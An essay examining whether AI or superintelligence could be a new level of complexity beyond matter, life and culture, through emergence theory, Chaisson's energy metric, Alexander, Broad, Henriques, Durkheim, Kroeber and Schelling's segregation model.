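# Is AI the next level of complexity after matter, life and culture?

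## What emergence and levels of complexity mean

Philosophers, scientists and historians have often described the history of the universe as a series of levels of complexity. In the usual version, matter came first, life arose from matter, and mind and culture arose from life. *A Brief History of Emergence*, a 2024 essay by Frederick Turner, Robert Stern and Roger Malina in the Athenaeum Review, describes three great steps since the universe began: matter with its stars and chemical elements, life with its ecosystems, and human civilisation. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be the next step, either in its present form or as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

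That expectation combines three claims:

1. Culture and social structure form a level of their own, above individual living things.
2. The levels that have already appeared give grounds to expect another.
3. AI is that next level.

A level here means a range of things that have their own regularities and are made of things from the level below. Culture is information, such as a language or a recipe, that individuals learn from one another rather than inherit through genes. Social structure is the pattern of relations, roles and rules that outlives the people who fill it. For example, the office of mayor remains when the mayor dies.

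A person can accept any one of the claims and reject the others. The sociologist Émile Durkheim held that society is a level of its own, but that view implies nothing about machines. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry count human society among the major transitions in evolution, which is a claim about the past. Someone else might expect a new level but think it will be a union of humans and machines. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. The second claim is the easiest to overlook, because past steps listed in order look like a trend.

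### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or regularities that its parts do not have on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends on its parts because it consists only of air, water and dust, but it has some autonomy because it holds its shape and follows a path while individual molecules come and go. The puzzle is how a thing can depend entirely on its parts and still be independent of them in any interesting sense.

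The Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised, offers a case simple enough to check by hand. It runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are live. The rule contains nothing about shapes or movement. Here is what follows from one arrangement of five live cells, the glider:

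```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At each step two cells die, two come alive and three survive. After four steps the original shape stands one cell lower and one cell to the right, and the cycle repeats unless something gets in its way. The glider has moved, although individual cells cannot move. Players can then reason about gliders without thinking about cells. Some patterns emit gliders at regular intervals, and others destroy any glider that hits them. Conway proved that such patterns can be arranged to carry out any computation.

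In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) used the Game of Life to make the idea of emergence precise. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule for the parts and the outside conditions, such as the starting position, but only by simulating the system step by step. A lone glider's movement is not weakly emergent, because working out four steps on paper is enough to predict its whole future. The appearance of a glider from another starting pattern can be weakly emergent, because in general nobody can tell whether one will form without running the game. Bedau ran two random scatters of live cells. One had produced no glider after 115 steps, while in the other a glider was taking shape by step 26. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down. No general shortcut is possible, because a computer can be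 built inside the game. A method for deciding whether any given pattern ever settles would therefore solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which mathematicians have proved unsolvable.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, draws the line slightly differently. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower domain, so gliders themselves qualify. He calls it strongly emergent when those truths cannot be deduced from the lower domain even in principle. Gliders are not strongly emergent, because the rule and the starting pattern determine everything about them.

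The two accounts of weak emergence differ on whether it depends on the observer. Surprise does, and in a 1990 note appended to the paper, Chalmers called emergence a psychological property. Bedau denies this of his own version, because even a being with unlimited computing speed would still have to go through the steps. Bedau's definition suits a discussion of levels better, because if emergence were only surprise, a level could disappear once people got used to it.

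Whether strong emergence exists is in dispute. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. He expects everything else, including economics, to follow from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" because it gives wholes a power over their parts that does not come from the parts. He adds that its defenders keep citing the same two authors from decades earlier. Who is right matters little to the debate about AI, because the claims that culture is a level and that AI is one need only weak emergence. But weak emergence is too common for its presence in AI to show that AI is a new level. As early as 1990, Chalmers listed artificial neural networks beside the Game of Life as standard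 examples of it.

### Anderson's argument

If everything obeys the laws of physics, why should chemistry or psychology have laws of their own? The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known answer in "More Is Different" (1972). He accepted the reductionist hypothesis, that the same fundamental laws govern minds, bodies and stones. But he rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis, which people often think follows from it, that a scientist who knew those laws could rebuild the universe from them.

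His argument rests on symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The laws of physics are the same on both sides of the hydrogens, and the nitrogen passes through to the other side and back some thirty billion times a second, so over time it spends equally long on each side. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule about twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with around forty atoms, is too large to flip, and the sugars that living things make all twist the same way. These larger molecules lack the symmetry of the laws that govern them, which physicists call broken symmetry. In very large collections of atoms, broken symmetry produces rigid crystals, magnets and superconductors, which a few particles could not form.

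Anderson pointed out that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone did so. He arranged the sciences in a rough ladder from particle physics up through chemistry, cell biology and psychology to the social sciences. What each science studies obeys the laws of the science below it, but each science still needs new concepts.

The evidence for emergence is much stronger at the lower levels of complexity than at the higher ones. Anderson's worked examples come from physics and chemistry, and he warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears there and how it appears in biology and culture. His argument makes it reasonable to look for regularities in society that psychology does not explain, but it gives no reason to expect a level above the social sciences.

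### Three tests for a new level

Writers who claim that a new level has emerged rely on one of three tests, often without saying so. The most permissive test requires regularities that people can state without details of the lower level. In Bedau's example, anyone can run the Game of Life on many random grids and measure how often a glider soon appears. The result is a small law about gliders that doesn't refer to any particular cell. Durkheim's case for treating society as a level relies on a test of this kind.

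A second test is whether there is a new way of storing and passing on information, as genes were for life and language was for human beings. The third is whether there is a new unit of natural selection, or evolutionary individual, that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection can act on it as a whole. An animal body meets this test because its cells leave descendants in the next generation only through the body's reproduction. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's major transitions involve a change in how information is passed on, a new unit of selection, or both.

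An ecosystem passes the test of regularities but fails those of information and selection. Biologists usually place ecosystems above organisms in the hierarchy of life, and a lake of pike and perch has regularities of its own. The numbers of predator and prey can rise and fall in linked cycles, which an ecologist can model with two equations without describing the anatomy of either fish. But the lake has no inheritance of its own, because the genes belong to the fish and lakes do not reproduce. Learned birdsong passes the test of information but fails that of selection. Young birds copy local songs from adults, so information travels outside the genes, but each bird still breeds as a separate individual.

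Any series that starts with matter has to use the test of regularities there, because stars and molecules do not inherit anything or compete to leave offspring. But traffic jams and tornadoes also pass that test, so they would be levels too. A writer who wants to list only matter, life, culture and AI must either explain why lesser regularities do not count or use a different test for the later levels. Two people can also agree on every fact about AI and disagree on whether it is a level, because one asks for regularities and the other for a new unit of selection.

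### Complexity has no agreed measure

There is no agreed scale of complexity. One would avoid this trouble, since a new level could then be whatever ranks well above the old ones. One candidate is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the thing. Random strings score highest on this measure because they have no pattern to shorten, so a description of a gas could score higher than a description of a cat. Another candidate is the number of kinds of parts, but it is unclear what counts as a part. Whatever the measure, evolution does not always add complexity. Parasites, for example, are often simpler than the free-living species they descend from.

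The astrophysicist Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes a quantity that anyone can measure. Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass:

$$\Phi_m = \frac{P}{m}$$

Chaisson divides by mass because stars handle vastly more energy than living things, which he considers more complex. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, which makes 2 ergs per second per gram. The companion paper, *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (Chaisson, 2011), converts this unit to watts per kilogram by dividing by 10,000, so the Sun comes to 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting person of 70 kilograms gives off around 100 watts, or 1.4 watts per kilogram. An accelerator card, a processor used to train AI models, weighs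 on the order of a kilogram and draws a few hundred watts.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 0.09 |
| Resting person | 1.4 |
| Animals, on average | 4 |
| Human society | 50 |
| AI accelerator card | a few hundred |

Chaisson's own averages rise from galaxies to society, roughly in the order in which the systems appeared. By this measure, the card would be more complex than the person who designed it. Chaisson (2014) accepts a ranking of this kind, putting plants and animals between 0.1 and 10 watts per kilogram and society and machines at 10 or more.

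Particular cases are harder to accept. Gram for gram, fast-growing bacteria respire many times faster than a resting person. By Chaisson's own figures, maize scores 2.25 watts per kilogram, which is also more than a resting person. His figure for a star ten times as massive as the Sun is 0.4 while it fuses oxygen, several times the average for plants. A 60-watt incandescent bulb weighing 30 grams would score 2,000.

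Chaisson has a partial answer. He writes that his energy rate densities are typical values for broad categories, whose members can differ by a factor of ten or more, and he grants that energy is probably not the only useful measure. This is a fair defence of the general trend, but it means the values can't rank one particular system against another, and the claim that AI stands above humanity depends on such a ranking. Chaisson (2013) describes a future epoch in which society and its devices have high energy rate densities. He calls it an extension of cultural evolution and does not treat machines' high values as the mark of a new kind of thing.

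The result also depends heavily on which mass is counted. For society, Chaisson divides the world's energy use, about 18 trillion watts, by the mass of human bodies alone, leaving out buildings, roads and machines. If these weigh even a thousand times as much as the people do, counting them would bring society down to about 0.05 watts per kilogram, below the average plant. Chaisson leaves them out because he thinks the flow through the human group is what matters. For the card, however, the whole mass is counted. A comparison between society and AI on these terms therefore mostly reflects a decision about what to include in each.

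### The objection that nature has no levels

Some philosophers think the layered view of the world is mistaken. In that view, atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, cells make up organisms and organisms make up groups, and everything belongs to one level. Markus Eronen, in "Levels of Organization: A Deflationary Account" (2015), and Angela Potochnik, in "Our World Isn't Organized into Levels" (2021), argue against relying on it.

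Ordinary biology shows how difficult it is to sort things into levels. A human body consists of cells, but also of bone mineral and blood plasma, which are not cells. A bacterium is both a cell and a whole organism. Sorting by size gives a different order, since a whale is larger than the entire population of many small species. Eronen proposes replacing talk of levels with two clearer notions, composition (what is part of what) and scale (how large or how fast things are). Potochnik suspects that the word "level" misleads researchers more often than it informs them.

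If they are right, their view most weakens the claim that past levels predict another. Extrapolation requires a series of steps of the same kind, and a tangle of part-whole relations at many scales is not such a series.

Defenders of levels have responded by weakening the idea. The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel treat levels as local to a particular mechanism. On their account, a heart valve is one level below the heart, but there is no fact about whether it shares a level with a leaf cell. Eronen criticizes that account too, but in 2018 he and Daniel Brooks argued that the idea of levels is still useful as a rough guide that helps scientists frame problems. This more modest notion seems to me the defensible one. It is enough for the claim about culture, which concerns only whether languages and institutions have regularities that a description of individual people would miss.

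A level consists of things from the range below, so a level above culture would have to consist of cultures or societies. But a single AI system consists of chips and software, and anyone who calls AI the next level must say what it is a level above. The most likely candidate for the next level is a larger whole that has people, institutions and machines as parts.

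## Alexander and Henriques: philosophical series with a level still to come

The idea that another level is still to come is at least a century old. Samuel Alexander (1859–1938), an Australian-born philosopher who worked in Britain, set it out in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* places him among the British emergentists, who held that mind emerges from matter. Alexander was equally confident that a level above mind would come and that nobody could know what it would be like.

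### Alexander's levels

Alexander started below matter. In his system the basic stuff of the world is Space-Time, and ordinary things are pieces of it. The simplest pieces are motions. When motions combine in a complicated enough way, the combination has a quality that simpler motions lack. In *The Order of Qualities* (1920), an extract from the book, he gives this rough order:

1. Motion, which has no quality except that of being motion.
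2. Physical matter, with mass, inertia and energy.
3. Matter with "secondary qualities" such as colour, smell and taste.
4. Life.
5. Mind.

Alexander included colour in the list because he rejected the view, common since Galileo, that it exists only for whoever sees it. He thought certain movements in a piece of ochre are yellow in the same way that certain processes in a brain are conscious.

At every step, part of a thing becomes complicated enough to carry a new quality, while the rest goes on as before. A living body still has weight, and its blood still presses on its artery walls. Only some of its physical and chemical processes amount to life, and only some of its living processes, in the brain, amount to mind. The biologist Hans Driesch had argued that life needs a separate directing agent, partly because a single cell taken from an early embryo can grow into a complete animal. Alexander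 replied that it was simpler to accept that matter arranged as it is in living bodies does things that other matter does not.

He took some of his terms from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who later gave his own account in *Emergent Evolution* (1923). Its opening Gifford lecture, *Emergence*, separates "resultants" from "emergents". The weight of a chemical compound is a resultant, because it is the sum of the ingredients' weights. Emergents are new properties that no such sum would give.

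Alexander held that a new quality is expressible "without residue" in terms of the level below, yet that nobody could have predicted it. To reconcile these claims, he imagined a calculator who knows the state of the universe at one instant and the law by which it changes. The calculator could predict where everything would be at any later time, but not which qualities would accompany those arrangements, unless he lived to observe them. In today's terms, Alexander's qualities are strongly emergent, because even complete knowledge of the parts would not reveal them, while the movements of the things that have those qualities are at most weakly emergent. He thought an investigator should accept new qualities with "natural piety", as facts that have no further explanation.

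Alexander's list was provisional. He was unsure whether chemistry is a level of its own, whether electrons come before matter, and how many levels lie between motion and matter, and he left those questions to scientists.

Society does not appear in Alexander's series. A speech that would leave one listener cold can start a riot in a crowd, but Alexander thought this happens because each listener catches the mood from his neighbours. In his view, a crowd, family or nation has no mind in addition to the minds of its members. He granted that a state has features that no single citizen has, but took this to mean only that groups of people are "not merely personal". That is awkward, because his case for life as a level is that a living body is physical and chemical but not *merely* so. The difference, for him, is that a living body is one new individual, whereas no nerves connect the members of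 a crowd as they connect the parts of a brain. Society might therefore pass the test of regularities and still fail Alexander's stricter test of being a new individual. He expected another level without accepting that culture is one.

### Why Alexander called the next quality deity

Alexander took religious feeling to be a real appetite for something higher than ourselves, and he asked whether the world has a place for such a thing. In *Deity and God*, a chapter from his Gifford Lectures, he concludes that it does, in the form of deity, the quality that comes after mind.

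Like "tomorrow", "deity" refers to different things depending on where the speaker stands. In a world that contained only motion, deity was matter, and for living things without minds it was mind. If the quality above mind ever arrives, the beings that possess it will have a deity of their own, one level further up. There would be many such beings, which Alexander calls angels or finite gods. He reserves the name God for the whole universe in so far as it tends towards the next quality, so God in this sense is always still coming into being.

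Alexander distinguished two ways of knowing a quality. A creature "enjoys" its own quality by living through it, as people live through their thoughts. It "contemplates" the qualities of lower levels by observing them, as a botanist studies the life of a plant. People cannot enjoy deity, because they do not have it, or contemplate it, because it lies above them. They can know only how it relates to the levels below.

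Alexander reasoned that just as mind rests on life, deity must rest on something of the order of mind, though not necessarily on human minds. He compared people who assume it must come from human minds to a race of seaweeds convinced that mind, when it came, would have to be the offspring of seaweeds. He also held that deity would differ from mind in kind, as mind differs from life, and would not be just a greater or better mind.

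He expected it because, in his view, time is endless and nothing about mind marks it as the last quality time can produce. He believed in a *nisus*, a striving in the universe that had already carried things from matter to life and mind.

### Broad's archangel and the smell of ammonia

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave a more exact account of why a new level might be unpredictable. He argued that someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will behave from its construction and the general rules that govern springs and moving bodies. He thought silver chloride was different because, as far as anyone then knew, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still be unable to deduce the properties of silver chloride without a sample of it.

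Broad therefore proposed that the world might contain "orders" of things, each made up of things from the order below. An intra-ordinal law connects properties within one order, such as reproduction and other characteristics of living bodies. A trans-ordinal law connects one order with the next. Under such a law, whenever things of the lower order come together in a certain arrangement, the whole has a particular new property that nobody could deduce from the laws already observed in lower orders. One possible example is a law that any body with a particular chemical make-up can reproduce. Some features of living things need no such law. Broad thought that much of the heart's beating might follow from ordinary physics and chemistry, and a living body has mass just as a stone does.

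To find the limits of prediction, he replaced the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry follows entirely from the behaviour of particles, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, a gas with three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. The archangel could also deduce what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know that these changes would come with a smell, let alone that particular smell, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

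The two examples have not held up equally well. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain how two hydrogen atoms form a bond, and physicists have since made much of chemistry calculable. Broad had allowed for this, writing that an apparently emergent law about physical behaviour might always reflect poor knowledge of the parts or weak mathematics. He thought that the emergence of smells and colours could not be explained away like this. The strong emergence that remains in his account therefore concerns experience, which is also where Chalmers locates it, and not the behaviour of new kinds of things, which is most of what people want to predict.

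### What a list of levels can predict

If the levels are strongly emergent, people can discover the law that leads to a new level only after an example of that level exists. Knowing the law that connects matter with life would not help them find the law that connects culture with whatever comes next. Even the archangel could not work out that law before the new level appeared.

Now suppose that the levels are weakly emergent. The next level then follows from its parts and their interactions, so we could foresee it by studying the parts, with a simulation if necessary. For a level above culture, the parts would presumably be people, institutions and machines. A good model of these would make the list of levels unnecessary, and knowing that life came from matter is not enough to build such a model.

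People have only one planet with cultures to inspect. If they could inspect a thousand and count how many went on to a further level, they could make a forecast without a model of the parts, as they can with gliders on random grids.

Can the list at least support the bare claim that *some* further level will come? Take the series matter, life, mind and culture. Each of its three steps did occur. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the chance of another success after $n$ successes and no failures:

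$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With $n = 3$, this comes to 4/5. But a record without failures was guaranteed, because only creatures with culture draw up such lists. They will find that every earlier step occurred, whether the chance of each was nine in ten or one in a million. The list would also look the same today if culture were the final level, so it gives no evidence on whether the series continues.

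The list leaves out the failures to reach the next level. Nobody has found life on Venus or Mars. Bacteria have lived for billions of years without acquiring minds, and most animals have never had a language. At each level, nearly everything stays where it is while one branch goes further.

Alexander's own argument relies on endless time rather than on counting steps, but endless time is not enough either. A lone glider on an infinite, empty grid keeps moving for ever and never produces anything new. Alexander called the *nisus* a verifiable fact, but we can verify only that new qualities have appeared, not that a striving produced them. He admitted that extending the *nisus* from mind to deity was an argument by analogy.

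Broad was more careful. He said that a believer in emergence must assume a general tendency for things of one order to combine into things of the next under suitable conditions, and that the universe would grow more varied only as long as those conditions lasted. He also said the believer must state the exact conditions for each step, identify which features of each order are irreducible, and deduce the rest. Without that work, the list of levels shows only that something can appear above the highest thing that exists at a given time, as happened after the age of bacteria. The list doesn't indicate when a new level would appear, so one in a billion years would fit it as well as one this century.

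### Henriques's Tree of Knowledge

Gregg Henriques, a psychologist at James Madison University in Virginia, says he sketched his Tree of Knowledge in 1997. It has four planes: Matter, Life, Mind and Culture. According to Wikipedia's *Tree of knowledge system*, they correspond to the physical, biological, psychological and social sciences. Henriques, Michalski and colleagues (2019) place the planes on a chart of complexity against time, with the time axis extending into the future.

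In Henriques's scheme, each plane above Matter begins with a new system for processing information. Genes mark the start of Life. Nervous systems mark the start of Mind, which he connects with the active, brain-controlled animals of the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. Language made up of statements marks the start of Culture. Henriques therefore places the minds of animals in general on the Mind plane and the human capacity to reflect and give reasons on the Culture plane, whereas Alexander had put both on a single level.

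Henriques bases his case for Culture as a separate plane on what he calls the justification hypothesis. A parent can ask a child why she took a sausage, and the child can answer that her brother said she could, but a dog cannot give a reason. Once people can make claims, others can challenge them. People learn which reasons their neighbours will accept, and over time they build shared bodies of justification such as law, religion and science. These have regularities that a description of animal behaviour would miss. A court, for example, decides whether a contract is valid from what the parties agreed and what the law requires, not from facts about their brains. Henriques's Culture is therefore narrower than learned tradition in general, because it excludes traditions such as birdsong, which songbirds learn but do not justify.

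Henriques suspects that another plane is coming. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that each plane came with a new networked system for processing and communicating information. Engineers built the parts of such a system in the twentieth century and joined them through the internet, so a digital plane may begin in the twenty-first. He calls this transition to a new plane the "fifth joint point", counting the origin of matter as the first. According to *Technology as a Fifth Joint Point in the Tree of Knowledge*, an AI-assisted summary of one of his talks, he left technology off the Tree for this reason.

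This is an advance on Alexander, because it names a condition that people can look for, which is roughly what Broad had asked of believers in emergence. It is less clear how far the condition can be relied on. Matter began without any information network, so the pattern rests on genes, nervous systems and language. Other systems also store and carry information but do not open a new plane in Henriques's scheme, among them the immune system's memory of past infections, writing and the telegraph. Henriques separates AI from writing because writing stores thoughts passively, while an AI system actively processes them. That difference is real, but it makes his case depend on what AI systems do with information rather than on the existence of a worldwide network, which people have mostly used to send one another language, the medium that Culture already had.

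The forecast is also very loose about what the new plane would contain. *The Fifth Joint Point*, another AI-assisted summary of his work, gives outcomes ranging from chaos to a society reorganised around wisdom. If both count as fulfilling the forecast, hardly any future in which digital technology remains important could prove it wrong.

### Dempsey's version and Visser's criticism

The writer Brendan Graham Dempsey turns the same four levels into a religion, which he calls Emergentism. In *Designing Meaning 3.0*, a chapter of his book on it, he cites Henriques and describes each step as a new way of learning. Life learns through DNA, mind through experience and culture through symbolic language. He then uses the four levels to group the 28 emergences that the biophysicist Harold Morowitz listed in 2002, which include stars, fish, great apes and agriculture. The same history can be divided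 into four steps or 28, which is a further reason to distrust any forecast that depends on counting them.

Dempsey marks the next emergence with a question mark and calls it "likely digitally-mediated". He places an endpoint beyond it, God consciousness, which the universe approaches but never reaches.

In *Brendan Graham Dempsey's Emergentism*, Frank Visser, a psychologist of religion in Amsterdam, disputes the use of past levels of complexity to predict future ones. He published the essay jointly with ChatGPT, so its arguments have to be judged on their merits. Its main point is that the repeated emergence of complexity does not show that the universe is driven towards it. Nor does the order of events on Earth prove that the steps were inevitable, since life may be rare and technological civilisation may be an accident. Visser thinks that people who know how history turned out tend to see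 all of it as preparation for themselves. He calls ideas about levels beyond culture "scenario-building".

Part of this criticism does not apply to Dempsey, who calls the further levels hypothetical and openly presents his scheme as theology. But calling them hypothetical does not answer the objection about direction, because in the same chapter he describes perfect knowledge as an attractor that has driven the development of the universe all along. Broad's position offers a better defence. A tendency that operates only under suitable conditions can produce a direction for a while without any goal, and its failure on most planets would not refute the claim that it exists. Anyone who takes this position gives up the promise of an endpoint and still has to say whether the conditions hold now.

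Visser compares Dempsey's endpoint with the Omega Point of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard held that human thought had formed a new layer around the Earth, the *noosphere*, much as living things had formed the biosphere. He expected this layer to grow denser and more united until human minds converged at the Omega Point. His next step was therefore a union of people, which did not require a machine that surpasses them. Later writers have added such a machine. For example, a series by Kazlev on Visser's website, Integral World, draws on Teilhard and places superintelligence between culture and the Omega Point.

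### What the schemes imply about superintelligence

In Alexander's scheme, superintelligence would count as the next level only if it had a quality that differed from thought as much as thought differs from digestion. He allowed for degrees of perfection within a level, so a machine that merely reasoned better than any human would be a more perfect mind at the same level.

It is unclear whether a computer could have a mind on his terms, because he held that anything with a mind must first be alive. But his definition of life is broad. He thought that organisms differ from machines mainly in being plastic rather than rigid, and that the right sort of machine "would be an organism". A sufficiently adaptable AI system could then be alive, have a mind and serve as the basis of something higher. His remark about the seaweeds rules out the objection that the next level must grow from human minds.

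Superintelligence matters less in Henriques's scheme. His planes are domains of behaviour that depend on networks, so the new one would consist of people, institutions and digital systems interacting. It could emerge without any single machine surpassing human beings, and a brilliant machine that communicated with nobody would not be enough to create it.

The schemes also have different implications for how well people could understand a superintelligence. A beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's next move, but can often follow it once someone explains it. If superintelligence is only a more powerful mind, people would be in the beginner's position, though some explanations might be too long for anyone to follow. If it had a new quality, they would be more like Alexander's seaweeds. Alexander adds that beings with deity might already exist without our recognising them. Dempsey likewise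 thinks that people must wait for a level above culture before they can begin to understand where the universe is heading.

Broad's account is less bleak than Alexander's. Once people have observed an instance of a new order, they can study it, and a trans-ordinal law is then as useful as any other law for prediction and control. Nobody could have deduced the smell of ammonia in advance, but chemists who have smelled it once recognise it and know which reactions will produce it. If superintelligence had strongly emergent properties, people might still learn to predict them, but only after someone had built it.

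## Durkheim's claim that society is a level of its own

Alexander left society out of his series of levels because he thought that a mood spreads through a crowd from one neighbour to the next, with no mind above the individual ones. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1858–1917) had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of crowd in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), the classic argument that society has a reality of its own. He wrote that people who are harmless alone can commit atrocities together, and that their own feelings may horrify them afterwards. He inferred that those feelings came from the group.

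### Social facts

The opening chapter, *What is a Social Fact?* (Durkheim, 1982), argues that sociology should study social facts, which are ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside individuals and have power over them. Law, money, language and religious belief are examples. Eating, sleeping and reasoning are not, even though everyone does them, because biology and psychology already cover them.

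Social facts exist before any given person. A believer finds the doctrines of his religion ready-made at birth, and a husband may have to look up his duties in a legal code. Social facts also outlast the person, since a currency stays in use when one of its users dies. And they constrain people. A person who breaks the law is punished, one who ignores the local way of dressing is laughed at, and a manufacturer who keeps to the methods of the previous century goes bankrupt. Most people hardly notice the pressure, because adults trained them as children to eat at set times, wash and obey until it became habit. Durkheim compares this pressure to the weight of the air, which nobody feels.

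Durkheim gives two definitions of a social fact, which he considers equivalent. The first is any way of acting that can exert an external constraint on the individual. The second is any way of acting that is general throughout a society and exists independently of its individual cases. A social fact is common because the group imposes it on its members, so sleeping does not qualify merely because everyone does it.

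The argument from independence has a gap. French would survive the death of any one speaker, which shows that it exists outside each speaker, but not that it exists outside all of them together. A rope is longer than any of its fibres, and any one of them could be replaced, yet the rope consists only of fibres and the way they twist together. Durkheim points out that a written law exists even while nobody is applying it, but a law would constrain no one if nobody could read it or nobody would enforce it.

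Durkheim also argued from statistics. In a national rate of births, marriages or suicides, he said, individual circumstances cancel out, and what remains expresses "a certain state of the collective mind". But a steady rate can arise without any collective force. If each of two million women independently has a 5 per cent chance of giving birth in a given year, about 100,000 will do so, and in most years the total will be within about 600 of that figure. It is harder to explain why the chance is 5 per cent in one country and half that in another, and law, religion and custom are obvious places to look for the reason.

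In the preface to the second edition (1901), Durkheim compared society to bronze, which is hard although the copper and tin in it are soft. Metallurgists have since explained this hardness by the size of tin atoms, which are larger than copper atoms and so distort the layers of copper and keep them from sliding easily. The hardness of bronze is weakly emergent because it follows from the parts and their arrangement. Durkheim made a stronger claim about society. In the book's fifth chapter, reproduced in *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*, he rejects attempts to explain social forms by individual psychology or intention. The question is whether society is more independent of its members than bronze is of its atoms.

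### Kroeber and Sapir

The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber made a similar case for culture, partly against writers who credited the achievements of nations to heredity. In *The Superorganic*, Kroeber (1917) observed that polar bears survive the cold because their species evolved thick fur, while people in the Arctic build closed houses and their babies are as naked as anyone else's. People also gained flight by building aeroplanes, without giving up their arms as birds gave up a pair of forelimbs for wings. He compared tradition to a letter, whose meaning doesn't lie in the fibre of the paper. In the same way, a person could have carried a different culture.

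Kroeber wrote that "civilization, as such, begins only where the individual ends," and his main evidence was simultaneous discovery. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Biologists ignored Mendel's 1865 laws of heredity until 1900, when three researchers rediscovered them within a few weeks of each other. Kroeber was sure that if those three had missed them, others would have found them within a year. He concluded that the timing of a discovery depends on the state of knowledge, not on who happens to be alive.

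The linguist Edward Sapir replied to Kroeber the same year in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917). He accepted much of the contrast between heredity and tradition but thought that Kroeber had picked convenient examples. Scientists converge on the same discoveries largely because they study the same world. Religion, art and politics have no such fixed subject matter, so it is much harder to argue that Jesus, Beethoven or Napoleon made no difference. Kroeber had partly conceded this when he wrote that Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would probably not have invented calculus.

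Sapir's second objection was to the idea of a new force. In his view, people think and act, and observers call some of those thoughts and actions social because they are passed on and because observers value them. Psychologically, they are no different in kind from the rest. He compared social science with geology. Everything in a mountain obeys physics and chemistry, but nobody could deduce the Alps from those sciences alone, because the Alps have a particular history. Likewise, nobody could deduce the French Republic from a complete psychology. So Sapir denied that society is an extra layer of reality, but he did not claim that psychologists could take over the study of it.

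### The individualist answer and Schelling's model

Methodological individualism is the view that social patterns must be explained through what individual people do. Its modern supporters often use a diagram called Coleman's boat, after the sociologist James Coleman. Suppose a government raises the tax on petrol and traffic falls. The tax changes the price each driver faces, each driver decides how much to drive, and the decisions add up to less traffic. Individualists deny that there is a further, direct link from tax to traffic. The philosopher Daniel Little is unconvinced, and in his blog post *Are there meso-level social causes?* (Understanding Society, 2012) he rejects the idea that a legal system's effect is only the combined effect of the individuals in it.

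The best-known demonstration on the individualist side comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. He suggested that readers try it with pennies and nickels. The small version below has six people of kind X, six of kind O and four empty squares, shown as dots.

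A person is content if at least half of the people in the surrounding squares (up to eight) are of his own kind. The squares are checked row by row from the top left, and each discontented person moves to the nearest empty square where he would be content. Distance is counted in steps up, down and sideways, and if there is a tie he takes the first such square in reading order. This repeats until everyone is content.

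```
start        after 4 moves    after 8 moves
X O X .        O . X X          . X X X
O X . O        . X . .          . X X X
X . O X        X O O X          O O O .
. O X O        O O X O          O O . O
```

Only one of the three neighbours of the X in the top left corner is an X, so he moves to the top right corner, where he has one X and one O beside him. The O who was next to him now has one O among three neighbours, so he moves into the empty corner. Each move changes the neighbourhoods of several other people. After eight moves everyone is content, and the two kinds live in separate halves. If we add up the neighbours of all twelve people, 16 out of 46 (35 per cent) were of the same kind at the start, and 40 out of 52 (77 per cent) are at the end.

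None of the individuals on the board wanted this separation. Every X would have been content with equal numbers of X and O neighbours, which everyone would have on an endless chequerboard. The rule they follow doesn't refer to halves or districts, yet it accounts for every step. The separation is a property of the whole board, and anyone can derive it with a pencil from what the individuals do.

Schelling got similar results on a board of 208 squares with 138 counters. At first about half of each counter's neighbours were of its own kind, and by the end about four-fifths or more were. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. When the rule required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to be of its own kind, the separation was slight. But separation also appeared under a rule that required three neighbours of the same kind and set no limit on neighbours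 of the other kind.

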